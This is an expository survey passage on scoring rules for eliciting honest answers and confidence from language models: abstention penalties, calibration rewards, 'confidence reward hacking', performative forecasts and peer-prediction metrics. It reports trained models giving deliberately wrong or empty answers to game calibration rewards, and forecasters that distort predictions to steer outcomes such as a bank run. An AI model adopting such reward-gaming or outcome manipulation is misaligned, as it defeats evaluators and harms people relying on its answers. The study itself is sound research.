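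Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below a reasonable answer that contained false claims. They conclude that adding a few specialized hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search fails. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, identify the same flaw in the usual reward for training reasoning models, which scores abstentions and errors the same.

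The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*), then an answer with probability *c* of being right has an expected score of

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*, so answering is worthwhile only above a confidence threshold set by the penalty. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser drops to 64 − 36 = 28.

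Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions, because how cautious a model should be depends on it. An evaluator can then vary the threshold and check whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

The penalty reveals less about a model's confidence than a strictly proper scoring rule does. It shows only whether that confidence is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer. A model also loses little by guessing when its confidence is just below the threshold. At the same threshold, a guess at 70% confidence loses 0.2 points on average, compared with 2.6 points for a guess at 10%.

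### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual-knowledge benchmark that penalizes errors but not refusals. Its net score ranges from −100 to 100 and is zero for a model with as many wrong answers as right ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm's page for the version launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at that stage, 68%, but a net score of only 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong and Carbon about 5%, so Fable 5.1 ranks above Carbon on accuracy but below it on net score.

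The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. It was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a rate of 50% makes 20 errors per hundred questions, while one with 20% accuracy and a rate of 30% makes 24. The rate would also be easy to game as a target, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. The net score discourages that strategy because the model would give up the points for correct answers.

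At least one prominent ranking now includes incentives to abstain. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the benchmark among the nine evaluations in the firm's overall Intelligence Index. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

The gap between 4% and 59% does not show that right-or-wrong grading causes guessing, because the models compared also differ in their training data, training methods and developers' choices about when they should refuse. More accurate models also face a different set of questions that they cannot answer. The rate counts both confident mistakes and guesses to which the model assigned a low probability. Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, and use grading to explain why the errors persist. Testing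 that explanation would require training otherwise identical models under different grading schemes.

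## When does a proper scoring rule still reward bad answers?

A strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report the probability they believe, but it assumes that they cannot affect the event. That assumption fails when a language model answers a question and then states its confidence, because the event is whether the answer is correct, and the model chooses the answer.

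Suppose a developer trains a model on the Brier score alone. If the model gives an answer with a 70% chance of being right and states a confidence of 70%, its expected loss is 0.21. If it answers "banana" to every question and states a confidence of 0%, its loss is zero, the best possible score. The stated confidence is accurate in both cases, but the "banana" answers are useless.

The logarithmic score has the same problem. Both rules treat the two outcomes alike, so an honest forecaster expects the best score when it is certain of the outcome, whether it reports 0% or 100%. A model that can't be sure of giving a right answer, as is often the case, can therefore expect a better score by giving an answer it knows is wrong, which is easy to do, and reporting 0% confidence in it.

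### Paying for correct answers as well

The obvious remedy is to add a reward for being right. Damani and colleagues do this in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model earns one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss on its stated confidence. If its answer has a probability *p* of being right and it states a confidence of *q*, its expected reward is

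*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

An honest model sets *q* = *p* and expects *p*². A better answer therefore always pays more, and a deliberate error earns nothing.

If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest model's expected score is *p* − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is negative when *p* is between 0 and about 0.65. A model that is 50% sure of its best answer has an expected score of −0.19 if it gives that answer and zero if it gives a deliberately wrong one.

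The table shows the expected reward for an honest model under four schemes.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

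Damani and colleagues derive a general condition. Let λ be the bonus for a correct answer, and let S(*q*, 1) and S(*q*, 0) be the losses for stating *q* when the answer is right and when it is wrong. An honest model expects

W(*p*) = λ*p* − *p*S(*p*, 1) − (1 − *p*)S(*p*, 0).

Suppose the model finds a slightly better answer, so that *p* rises a little. Its stated confidence rises too, but this has no first-order effect on the reward, because an honest confidence is already the best one. What remains is the effect of being right more often:

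W′(*p*) = λ − [S(*p*, 1) − S(*p*, 0)].

Better answers never lower the expected reward if and only if S(*p*, 1) − S(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every confidence *p*, where λ is the bonus for a correct answer. The left side is the extra loss from being right rather than wrong at confidence *p*. It is largest at low confidence, where a correct answer counts as a forecasting error. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

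The condition also limits how far an evaluator can scale up the score. Multiplying the Brier score by a larger *k* penalizes lies about confidence more heavily, but once *k* exceeds the bonus, deliberate errors score higher than some honest attempts. The evaluator therefore has to raise the bonus along with *k*.

RLCR does not satisfy tracking, because a less accurate strategy can earn a higher reward if its confidence is better calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time but always reports 100% confidence has an expected reward of 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, while one that is right 50% of the time and reports 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.25. The incentive to improve is also weak on the hardest questions. For a calibrated model, raising the chance of a correct answer from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

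### Training a model on the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They trained another copy on 15,000 math problems and compared both with models rewarded only for correctness.

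The main measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
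| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks it roughly halved the calibration error to 0.21, but that is still seven times the error on HotpotQA. The theorem doesn't guarantee better calibration on unfamiliar tasks, because it describes the best strategy for the training reward, which doesn't cover them.

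A low calibration error is also easier to achieve than it sounds. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and states 62.1% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right. Its Brier loss would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the RLCR model, so the RLCR model's confidence is only modestly informative. When one of the RLCR model's answers is right and another is wrong, the right one has the higher confidence about 69% of the time.

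The reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

Another experiment used the Brier score alone as the reward, starting from a model already trained for accuracy. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% when the same reward applied only to the part of the output containing the uncertainty analysis and the confidence. Training then no longer adjusted the answer to suit the score, so the assumption behind proper scoring rules held again. Calibration error in this version was 0.08, somewhat worse than with RLCR.

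The logarithmic score gave mixed results. In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. When the reward was correctness plus the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the model trained with RLCR reached 34.4% accuracy. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score answered 59.5% of questions correctly, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate errors.

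### Confidence reward hacking

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found deliberate errors on ordinary datasets. They call it "confidence reward hacking" when a model answers wrongly, or gives up, to make its confidence well calibrated.

They study any scheme that gives a reward of *f*(*c*) for a correct answer with confidence *c* and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. They call a scheme non-hackable if honest confidence is optimal and an honest model's expected reward never falls as its answers improve. A smooth proper scheme is non-hackable exactly when, at confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. This is because an honest model's expected reward changes at the rate *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*) as its answers improve, and that rate is smallest at zero confidence. The Brier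 score alone fails this condition, since a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. RLCR meets it because both earn 0.

Tan and colleagues connect these schemes to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed, under which a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. Averaging the resulting rewards over thresholds, with any non-negative weights, produces a non-hackable scheme. Every non-hackable scheme is an average of this kind, apart from a possible extra bonus for correctness. Equal weights give *f*(*c*) = *c* and *g*(*c*) = *c* + ln(1 − *c*), which they call the Brier-log hybrid. RLCR corresponds to weights of 2(1 − *t*), which emphasize low thresholds more.

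They trained three small models on up to four datasets. The table gives some accuracies for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random and on DeepMath, a set of math problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA with removals, easy | HotpotQA with removals, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
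| Log alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

With the Brier or logarithmic score alone, accuracy never exceeded 0.03% on any dataset. Schemes that combined correctness with a confidence score often failed selectively when they weighted confidence too heavily. With twice the Brier score, accuracy on the altered HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because a deliberate error scores better than an honest attempt only when the model's chance of being right is below 50%. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss selective hacking if average accuracy still rises during training.

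Hacking did not appear in every setting where the theory allows it. On the original HotpotQA, both of these schemes kept accuracy within about a percentage point of correctness-only training. The questions there come with all the necessary paragraphs, so giving up is probably worthwhile on fewer of them. This may also explain the earlier result for the logarithmic score, since Damani and colleagues measured accuracy on questions that had all the necessary paragraphs.

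The logarithmic score caused no harm when its weight was 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. Confidences in these experiments could not go below about 0.5%, which limits the extra loss for an unexpectedly correct answer. At this weight, the bonus is always at least as large as that loss. Developers who want to use the logarithmic score can therefore restrict the range of confidences and reduce the score's weight.

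Non-hackable schemes offer a guarantee about the best strategy, but training may not find that strategy. These schemes mostly matched correctness-only training. The main exception was the Brier-log hybrid on DeepMath, where accuracy on easy problems was 20 percentage points lower.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The model earns a point for every correct answer, minus the average Brier loss over the set. With three answers, each correct one still earns a full point, but each answer's Brier loss counts only a third as much, so a deliberate error is even less attractive than in RLCR. On a medical diagnosis dataset, sets of three answers contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from an RLCR model. But the accuracy of the top answer fell from 55% to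 43%, so the method suits a user who wants a list of possibilities better than one who wants a single diagnosis.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Making a forecast can also change the probability of the outcome, and researchers call such a forecast performative. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a performative forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, and they use this as their standard of honesty.

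In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points, where the actual chance of a run matches the forecast after readers react, are 10%, 60% and 90%. Their expected losses under the Brier score are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But with the formula used for the readers' reaction, a forecast of 100% raises the actual chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected loss of only 0.054. No other forecast has a lower expected loss, so the rule rewards the AI for forecasting that a run is certain, which makes one very likely.

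The expected Brier loss is the squared error of the forecast plus *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the actual probability. The first term measures inaccuracy and the second measures unpredictability. An ordinary forecaster controls only the first term, but a performative forecaster, whose forecast affects *p*, can accept some inaccuracy to make the outcome more predictable. Starting from a fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability it produces, a small exaggeration adds inaccuracy in proportion to its square but usually changes unpredictability in direct proportion, so some exaggeration lowers the expected loss. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

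The error is small if the forecaster has little influence on the event. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the gap between the forecast with the best expected score and the actual probability is at most *L* × |forecast − 0.5|, where *L* is the most that the actual probability can move per unit of change in the forecast. With *L* = 0.1, if that forecast is 90%, it is off by at most four percentage points.

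### Removing the incentive to influence

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential scoring rules that keep the error below any chosen level, provided the evaluator knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. However, these rules make the penalties for misreporting extremely uneven, and a misreport near 67% may lose vastly more points than an equal one near 50%. The researchers prove that any rule with such a guarantee has this unevenness, and that for three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

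Another option is to retrain a forecaster repeatedly on the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts, without rewarding it for influencing those outcomes. Under suitable conditions, its forecasts settle at a fixed point. In the bank example, they settle at 10% if the first forecast is below 60% and at 90% if it is above 60%. The process produces honest forecasts but may still cause a bank run.

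Sometimes no fixed point exists, meaning that no forecast stays accurate once people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For some patients, the risk is 90% without this care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high, and any forecast of 70% or less is too low. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, which denies these patients the extra care.

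The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that a correct set of forecasts always exists if the forecasts affect the outcome only through the decision. But the forecaster can still give a false forecast for the option that the decision-maker rejects. In the hospital example, the forecaster scores best by correctly predicting a 90% risk without extra care and falsely predicting an even higher risk with it. The unit then withholds the care, the patients die at the predicted rate, and the false forecast is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones such as a constant score, is proper for every way the decision might depend on the forecasts.

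Researchers have proposed several ways around this result:

- **Random decisions.** The decision-maker sometimes picks each option at random and gives more weight to forecasts about rarely chosen options. This exposes every forecast to a test, but the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care that it believes would save a life.
- **Payment by results.** The forecaster earns more when the decision turns out well. The evaluator then has to put a value on every outcome, and the forecaster has no strict reason to get the probabilities right. Boeken and colleagues add a small proper score to fix the second problem, which resembles the combination of correctness and calibration in RLCR. The added score must be smaller than the difference in value between any two options.
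- **Removing unpredictability from the score.** The evaluator estimates how far the forecast was from the actual frequency, and ignores how predictable the outcome was. This requires at least two comparable cases for every option that comes up, and still does not test forecasts about options that nobody chose.

Hudson's own proposal is to make two or more forecasters compete, with each one's score measured relative to the others'. Steering the decision towards a more predictable option then gives no forecaster an advantage, because it benefits them all equally. Suppose a manager wants to choose the project with the better chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. A single forecaster does better by claiming that the first project has only a 20% chance, because the manager then chooses the second, which is easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss falls from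 0.25 to 0.19. With two forecasters, the manager can use the more favourable forecast for each project. If the rival honestly reports 50%, the manager chooses the first project, and the liar's expected loss is 0.09 higher than the rival's.

Hudson proves that the decision-maker picks the best option in every equilibrium, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a simulation with eight options and eight outcomes, models trained without competition became better at predicting the chosen option but worse at predicting the options overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models trained against a copy of themselves avoided both problems. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and one version of competition reduced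 it faster than removing the reward for influence did.

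## Why does distorting a report lose information?

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome, which many tasks never provide. Unlike the weather after a forecast, the correct mark for an essay is never revealed. But an evaluator can still measure how closely one student's marks are related to another's. If distorting the marks always weakens that relationship, the evaluator can penalize distortion without knowing any of the correct marks.

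Suppose two students, Ann and Ben, separately grade the same large pile of essays as "good" or "weak". Each grades half of the essays as good, and they agree on 80% of the pile. Two graders would agree about this often if each graded about 89% of the essays correctly and their errors were independent.

### Measuring what two reports share

Ann and Ben agree on "good" for 40% of the essays and on "weak" for another 40%, and each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs on 10%. If their marks were unrelated, each of these four pairs of marks would occur on 25% of the essays. The ratio *r* is a pair's actual frequency divided by its frequency if the marks were unrelated. It is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for the pairs that agree and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 for the pairs that disagree.

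Mutual information measures how far these ratios are from 1. The general version, *f*-mutual information, is

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x) P(y) *f*(*r*(x, y)),

where X is Ann's mark, Y is Ben's, the sum runs over all pairs of marks, and *f* is any convex function with *f*(1) = 0. If the marks are unrelated, every ratio is 1 and the information is zero. Two choices of *f* matter most here:

- Total-variation information uses *f*(*r*) = ½|*r* − 1|. In the example, both 1.6 and 0.4 give 0.30, so the total is 0.30. (Some papers leave out the ½, which doubles the figure.)
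- Shannon information uses *f*(*r*) = *r* log₂ *r* and comes out in bits. In the example it is 0.28 bits.

Total-variation information measures how well someone can do at a guessing game. The player sees one mark from Ann and one from Ben, and guesses whether they belong to the same essay or to two essays drawn at random, with both cases equally likely. The best strategy is to guess "same essay" when the marks agree and "random essays" otherwise, and it is right 65% of the time. In general, the best success rate is 50% plus half the total-variation information. TVD-MI has a language model play this game with written reports.

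Shannon information measures how much Ann's mark improves a forecast of Ben's. Without Ann's mark, the best forecast is 50% for each mark, with an expected logarithmic loss of 1 bit. With it, the best forecast gives an 80% chance that Ben's mark matches hers, and the expected loss falls to 0.72 bits, an improvement of 0.28 bits.

### The data-processing inequality

Now suppose Ann secretly reverses a random 20% of her marks before handing them in. Her reports then agree with Ben's on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the essays. Total-variation information falls to 0.18 and Shannon information to 0.10 bits. If she instead marks every essay "good", both fall to zero.

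The data-processing inequality guarantees that no such change can increase the information. As Xu and colleagues state it, if X′ is any transformation of X, random or not, that has no additional access to Y, then

I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

For total variation, the guessing game gives a short proof. A player who has Ann's honest marks can distort them in the same way and then make the same guesses as a player who has only the distorted marks. Honest marks therefore always allow at least as high a success rate.

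For other choices of *f*, the proof uses averaging. When Ann reports "good", there is an 80% chance that she thought the essay good and a 20% chance that she reversed a "weak". The new ratio for pairs that agree is therefore an average of the old ones, 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36, and the ratio for pairs that disagree is 0.64. Distortion mixes high ratios with low ones and pulls them towards 1. Because *f* is convex, its value at an average is never greater than the average of its values, so the information cannot rise.

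Some distortions lose no information, however. If Ann had been sorting weak essays into "weak, typed" and "weak, handwritten", and this distinction had no bearing on Ben's mark, she could merge the two categories without losing any information about his mark. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that this holds for every measure that obeys the inequality. Splitting the merged category at random in the right proportions would restore the original statistics, so the merger can't have lowered the information.

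Total variation also ignores some distinctions that do matter. Suppose Ann divides her good essays equally into "good" and "excellent", and Ben approves of 70% of the first group and 90% of the second. If she marks them all "good" instead, Shannon information falls from 0.30 to 0.28 bits, but total-variation information stays at 0.30. Both marks made Ben's approval more likely than usual, and total variation adds up these deviations regardless of how they are split between the two. With a strictly convex *f*, as in Shannon's measure, mixing signals that imply different things about the partner's report always lowers the measured information.

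### Blackwell's theorem

A loss of information matters to the teacher only if it leads to worse decisions. A signal is a garbled version of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise or merging categories. In 1953, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one signal is a garbled version of another exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their options and payoffs, can do at least as well on average with the original signal.

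A garbled signal is never more useful than the original. The argument is the same as in the guessing game, since a decision-maker with the original could always garble it first. The converse is harder to prove and more surprising. If one signal is not a garbled version of another, it is more useful than the other for at least one decision.

A teacher who passes or fails essays according to Ann's honest marks is right 89% of the time. If Ann reverses 20% of her marks, the teacher is right 73% of the time, and no other way of using the marks would do better.

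Choosing a forecast that will be scored by a proper scoring rule is another such decision. The best forecast of Ben's mark has an expected Brier loss of 0.16 with Ann's honest marks, 0.22 with the garbled marks, and 0.25 with no marks. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) uses this fact to build an information measure from any proper scoring rule.

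Blackwell's theorem compares a signal only with its own garbled versions. Mutual information also ranks signals that are not garbled versions of each other, and it can rank the less useful one higher. Suppose Ben is a teacher who is always right, and Ann can grade essays in two ways. She can read quickly and grade 80% of them correctly, or she can fail only the essays with a fatal error that occurs in half of the weak essays and no good ones, and grade 75% correctly. The second method carries 0.31 bits about Ben's mark, while the first carries only 0.28. A payment based on Shannon information would pay more for the less accurate method, so it does not satisfy tracking.

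Total variation gives the opposite ranking, with values of 0.25 and 0.30 for the two methods. Neither ranking is right for everyone, because a teacher who wants to fail only essays that certainly deserve it would prefer the search for fatal errors.

### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck use the inequality to design a payment rule. Each student reports a signal, and the evaluator picks another student at random as a partner and pays the first student the mutual information between the two sets of reports. A reporting strategy can only process what the student observed, so the inequality implies that no strategy earns more than honest reporting. This holds whatever the partner does, so honesty is a dominant strategy, though every strategy earns zero if the partner marks everything "good".

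The same inequality applies to Ann's partner, Ben. If Ann garbles her marks, his score can't rise, and under Shannon information it falls if he is honest.

The rule also discourages partial effort. Suppose Ann reads 60% of the essays and tosses a coin for the rest. Her marks agree with Ben's on 68% of the essays, the same as if she had read them all and reversed a random 20% of her marks. Under total variation she earns 0.18, which is 60% of the full payment. Under Shannon information she earns 0.10 bits, about a third of the full payment. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that under any *f*-mutual information, the payment is never more than proportional to the fraction of essays read. If every essay takes the same effort, a student therefore does best by reading either all of them or none. Their proof assumes that marks given without effort are unrelated to anyone else's.

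Kong and Schoenebeck concede that the basic rule involves some "wishful thinking", because the evaluator would have to know the exact probabilities of all pairs of signals. They solve this by having both students answer many similar questions and counting how often each pair of answers occurs. The guarantee is exact only with infinitely many questions, and practical peer-prediction mechanisms differ mainly in how they work with fewer questions.

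### Does lower information mean worse work?

In the first version of their paper, Robertson and Koyejo use this inequality to justify their claim that distortion lowers both score and quality. The table tests the claim on the grading example. In the last two rows, each essay is on one of four equally common topics, the topics are unrelated to quality, and Ben's reports mention the topic.

| What Ann reports | Total-variation information | Shannon information (bits) | Marks that are right |
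|---|---|---|---|
| Honest marks | 0.30 | 0.28 | 89% |
| A random 20% of marks reversed | 0.18 | 0.10 | 73% |
| "Good" for every essay | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Every mark reversed | 0.30 | 0.28 | 11% |
| Honest marks plus the topic | 0.75 | 2.28 | 89% |
| Random marks plus the topic | 0.75 | 2.00 | 50% |

The claim holds for random reversals and blanket approval, where score and accuracy fall together. It fails in the fourth row, where accuracy collapses but the score does not fall, and in the last row, where accuracy falls and the score rises.

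### Reversing every mark

Kong proves that completely reversing the marks earns the same as honest reporting. Reversing the marks can't raise the information, and reversing them again, which restores the originals, can't raise it either, so the information must stay the same. The argument works for any relabelling and any measure that satisfies the data-processing inequality. A five-mark scale has 119 dishonest relabellings, and each earns exactly as much as honest reporting.

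Robertson and Koyejo's first version includes a uniqueness theorem showing that any payment rule that meets their conditions must pay *f*-mutual information. The theorem does not prove that honesty is the only best strategy, because the conditions allow other strategies, including complete reversal, to tie with it. Their definition of *f*-mutual information also requires *f* to be strictly convex, which excludes total variation.

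Changing the formula would not solve the problem on its own. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the evaluator knows nothing in advance about the signals, no truthful scheme can always pay honesty more than relabelling. Suppose 70% of the essays in one course are good, and 30% are good in a second course that is otherwise its mirror image. If the students in the first course reverse all their marks, their reports look exactly like honest reports from the second course, so the two classes must earn the same. Likewise, students who reverse their marks in the second course must earn the same as honest students in the first. If honesty always paid more than reversing, honest students in the first course would therefore have to earn more than honest students in the second, and also less than them, which is impossible.

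Kong and Schoenebeck don't worry much about relabelling, because it seems unnatural, is risky and takes as much effort as honesty. That is reasonable for students who grade alone, but less reassuring for a system trained on the score, because the score does not favour honest labels over reversed ones.

A teacher who knows the correct marks for just five essays can almost always tell an accurate grader from one who reverses every mark. A grader who is right 89% of the time will get most of the five right with 99% probability, and one who reverses those marks will almost always get most of them wrong. Paying for literal agreement would also penalize Ann if she were the only one to reverse her marks, because her agreement with Ben would drop to 20%. But if the whole class reversed its marks, agreement would return to 80%.

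In one test, Xu and colleagues reverse a review's verdict but keep its vocabulary and structure, and they expect a good metric to give it a lower score. The data-processing inequality does not require a lower score, because reversing every verdict in the same way preserves the information. If the score does fall, the cause must be how the metric interprets the words.

### Adding details that both reports share

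In the last two rows of the table, Ann names each essay's topic. This raises her total-variation score from 0.30 to 0.75, although the teacher already knows the topics. It also removes her reason to grade carefully, because she would score 0.75 even if her marks were random. If two reports name the same topic, the best guess in the guessing game is that they concern the same essay, whatever the marks are. Accurate marks still raise her score under Shannon information, but they account for only 0.28 of the 2.28 bits.

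The inequality doesn't rule this out, because nobody could work out the topic from an honest "good" or "weak", so adding the topic is not post-processing of the honest report. One could instead define Ann's signal as everything she noticed about the essay, including the topic. The inequality would then apply, but in favour of the longer report, because a bare mark would be a garbled version of what she saw.

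Paying for mutual information alone is a serious problem for tasks such as summarization, which require leaving things out. Suppose two writers independently summarize the same article. Each summary is derived from the article, so if one writer submitted a complete copy instead, it would share at least as much information with the other writer's summary as any good summary would. The payment for a summary would therefore never be higher than the payment for the copy.

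An agent can also replace the intended signal with one that others share more reliably. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example in which graders judge an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time but all agree on its length, which is unrelated to quality. Two graders who report quality agree on 58% of essays and share total-variation information of 0.08, while two who report length always agree and share 0.50. The inequality does not apply to this switch because length is not a distorted version of the quality judgment.

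A later version of Robertson and Koyejo's paper makes a considerably narrower claim. It acknowledges that the theory does not cover an agent that adds as much detail from the source as possible, whether useful or not. Such an agent might raise its measured overlap with other reports while producing work that people consider worse. Total variation limits how high the score can go, but the agent could still outrank honest competitors. The later version also states that the metric measures information shared with peers rather than correctness, and recommends using it alongside judgment from the relevant field. The link between the metric and quality now depends on quality being aligned with preserving information.

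### When the link holds

For the original claim to hold, four conditions have to be met:

- The agent changes the report using only its own signal and chance. This excludes added topics and a switch to a different signal.
- The reports are related to each other only through the quality that the evaluator cares about. If a distorted mark told the teacher as much about an essay's quality as the honest one, it would also tell as much about anything connected to Ann's mark only through quality, including Ben's mark. The score would then stay the same, so a lower score means that the report has lost information about quality.
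- Somebody's decision depends on the lost information. If Ann stops distinguishing "excellent" from "good", a teacher who only needs to pass or fail essays loses nothing, but one who awards a prize does.
- Readers already make the best use of the honest report. The student who corrects for harsh first impressions shows why: adding five to every mark loses no information, but helps a reader who takes the marks at face value.

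The third condition is needed because Blackwell's theorem guarantees only that a garbled signal is never better than the original, and the garbled signal may be equally good for a particular decision. The fourth is needed because the theorem assumes a decision-maker who knows how the signal was produced. Even when all four conditions hold, only a lower score implies lower quality. A complete reversal leaves the score unchanged, so the evaluator needs another way to detect it.

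Simple marks from independent graders can come close to meeting these conditions. Free-text reviews rarely meet the second, because two reviews of the same paper share its subject, terminology and reported results, whatever either reviewer thinks of it. An evaluator could ask reviewers for separate judgments on fixed questions, or compare only reviews of papers on the same topic, so that naming the topic doesn't raise the score. For example, if Ann and Ben's essays were all on one topic, honest marks would again score 0.30 and random marks zero, with or without the topic added.

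## How can reports be scored when there is no answer key?

The simplest scheme, called output agreement, awards two graders a point whenever their marks match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 game in which two players label the same image. The scheme rewards honesty only if each grader thinks their partner's most likely mark matches their own. This condition often fails when one mark is much more common than the other.

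Suppose 90% of the essays in a pile are good, and Ann and Ben each judge 80% of essays correctly, with independent errors. Ann finds 26% of the essays weak: 18% are good essays she misjudges, and 8% are weak. An essay she finds weak therefore has a 0.18/0.26 = 69% chance of being good, and the chance that Ben marks it "good" is 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 62%. If Ann earns one point for matching Ben's mark, she expects 0.62 points for marking the essay "good" and only 0.38 for honestly marking it "weak".

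If Ann and Ben both grade honestly, they agree on 68% of the essays. If Ann marks every essay "good" while Ben stays honest, they agree on 74%, so honesty is not an equilibrium when graders are scored on agreement. If both mark every essay "good", they always agree, but the teacher learns nothing about the essays.

### Scoring a prediction of the partner's mark

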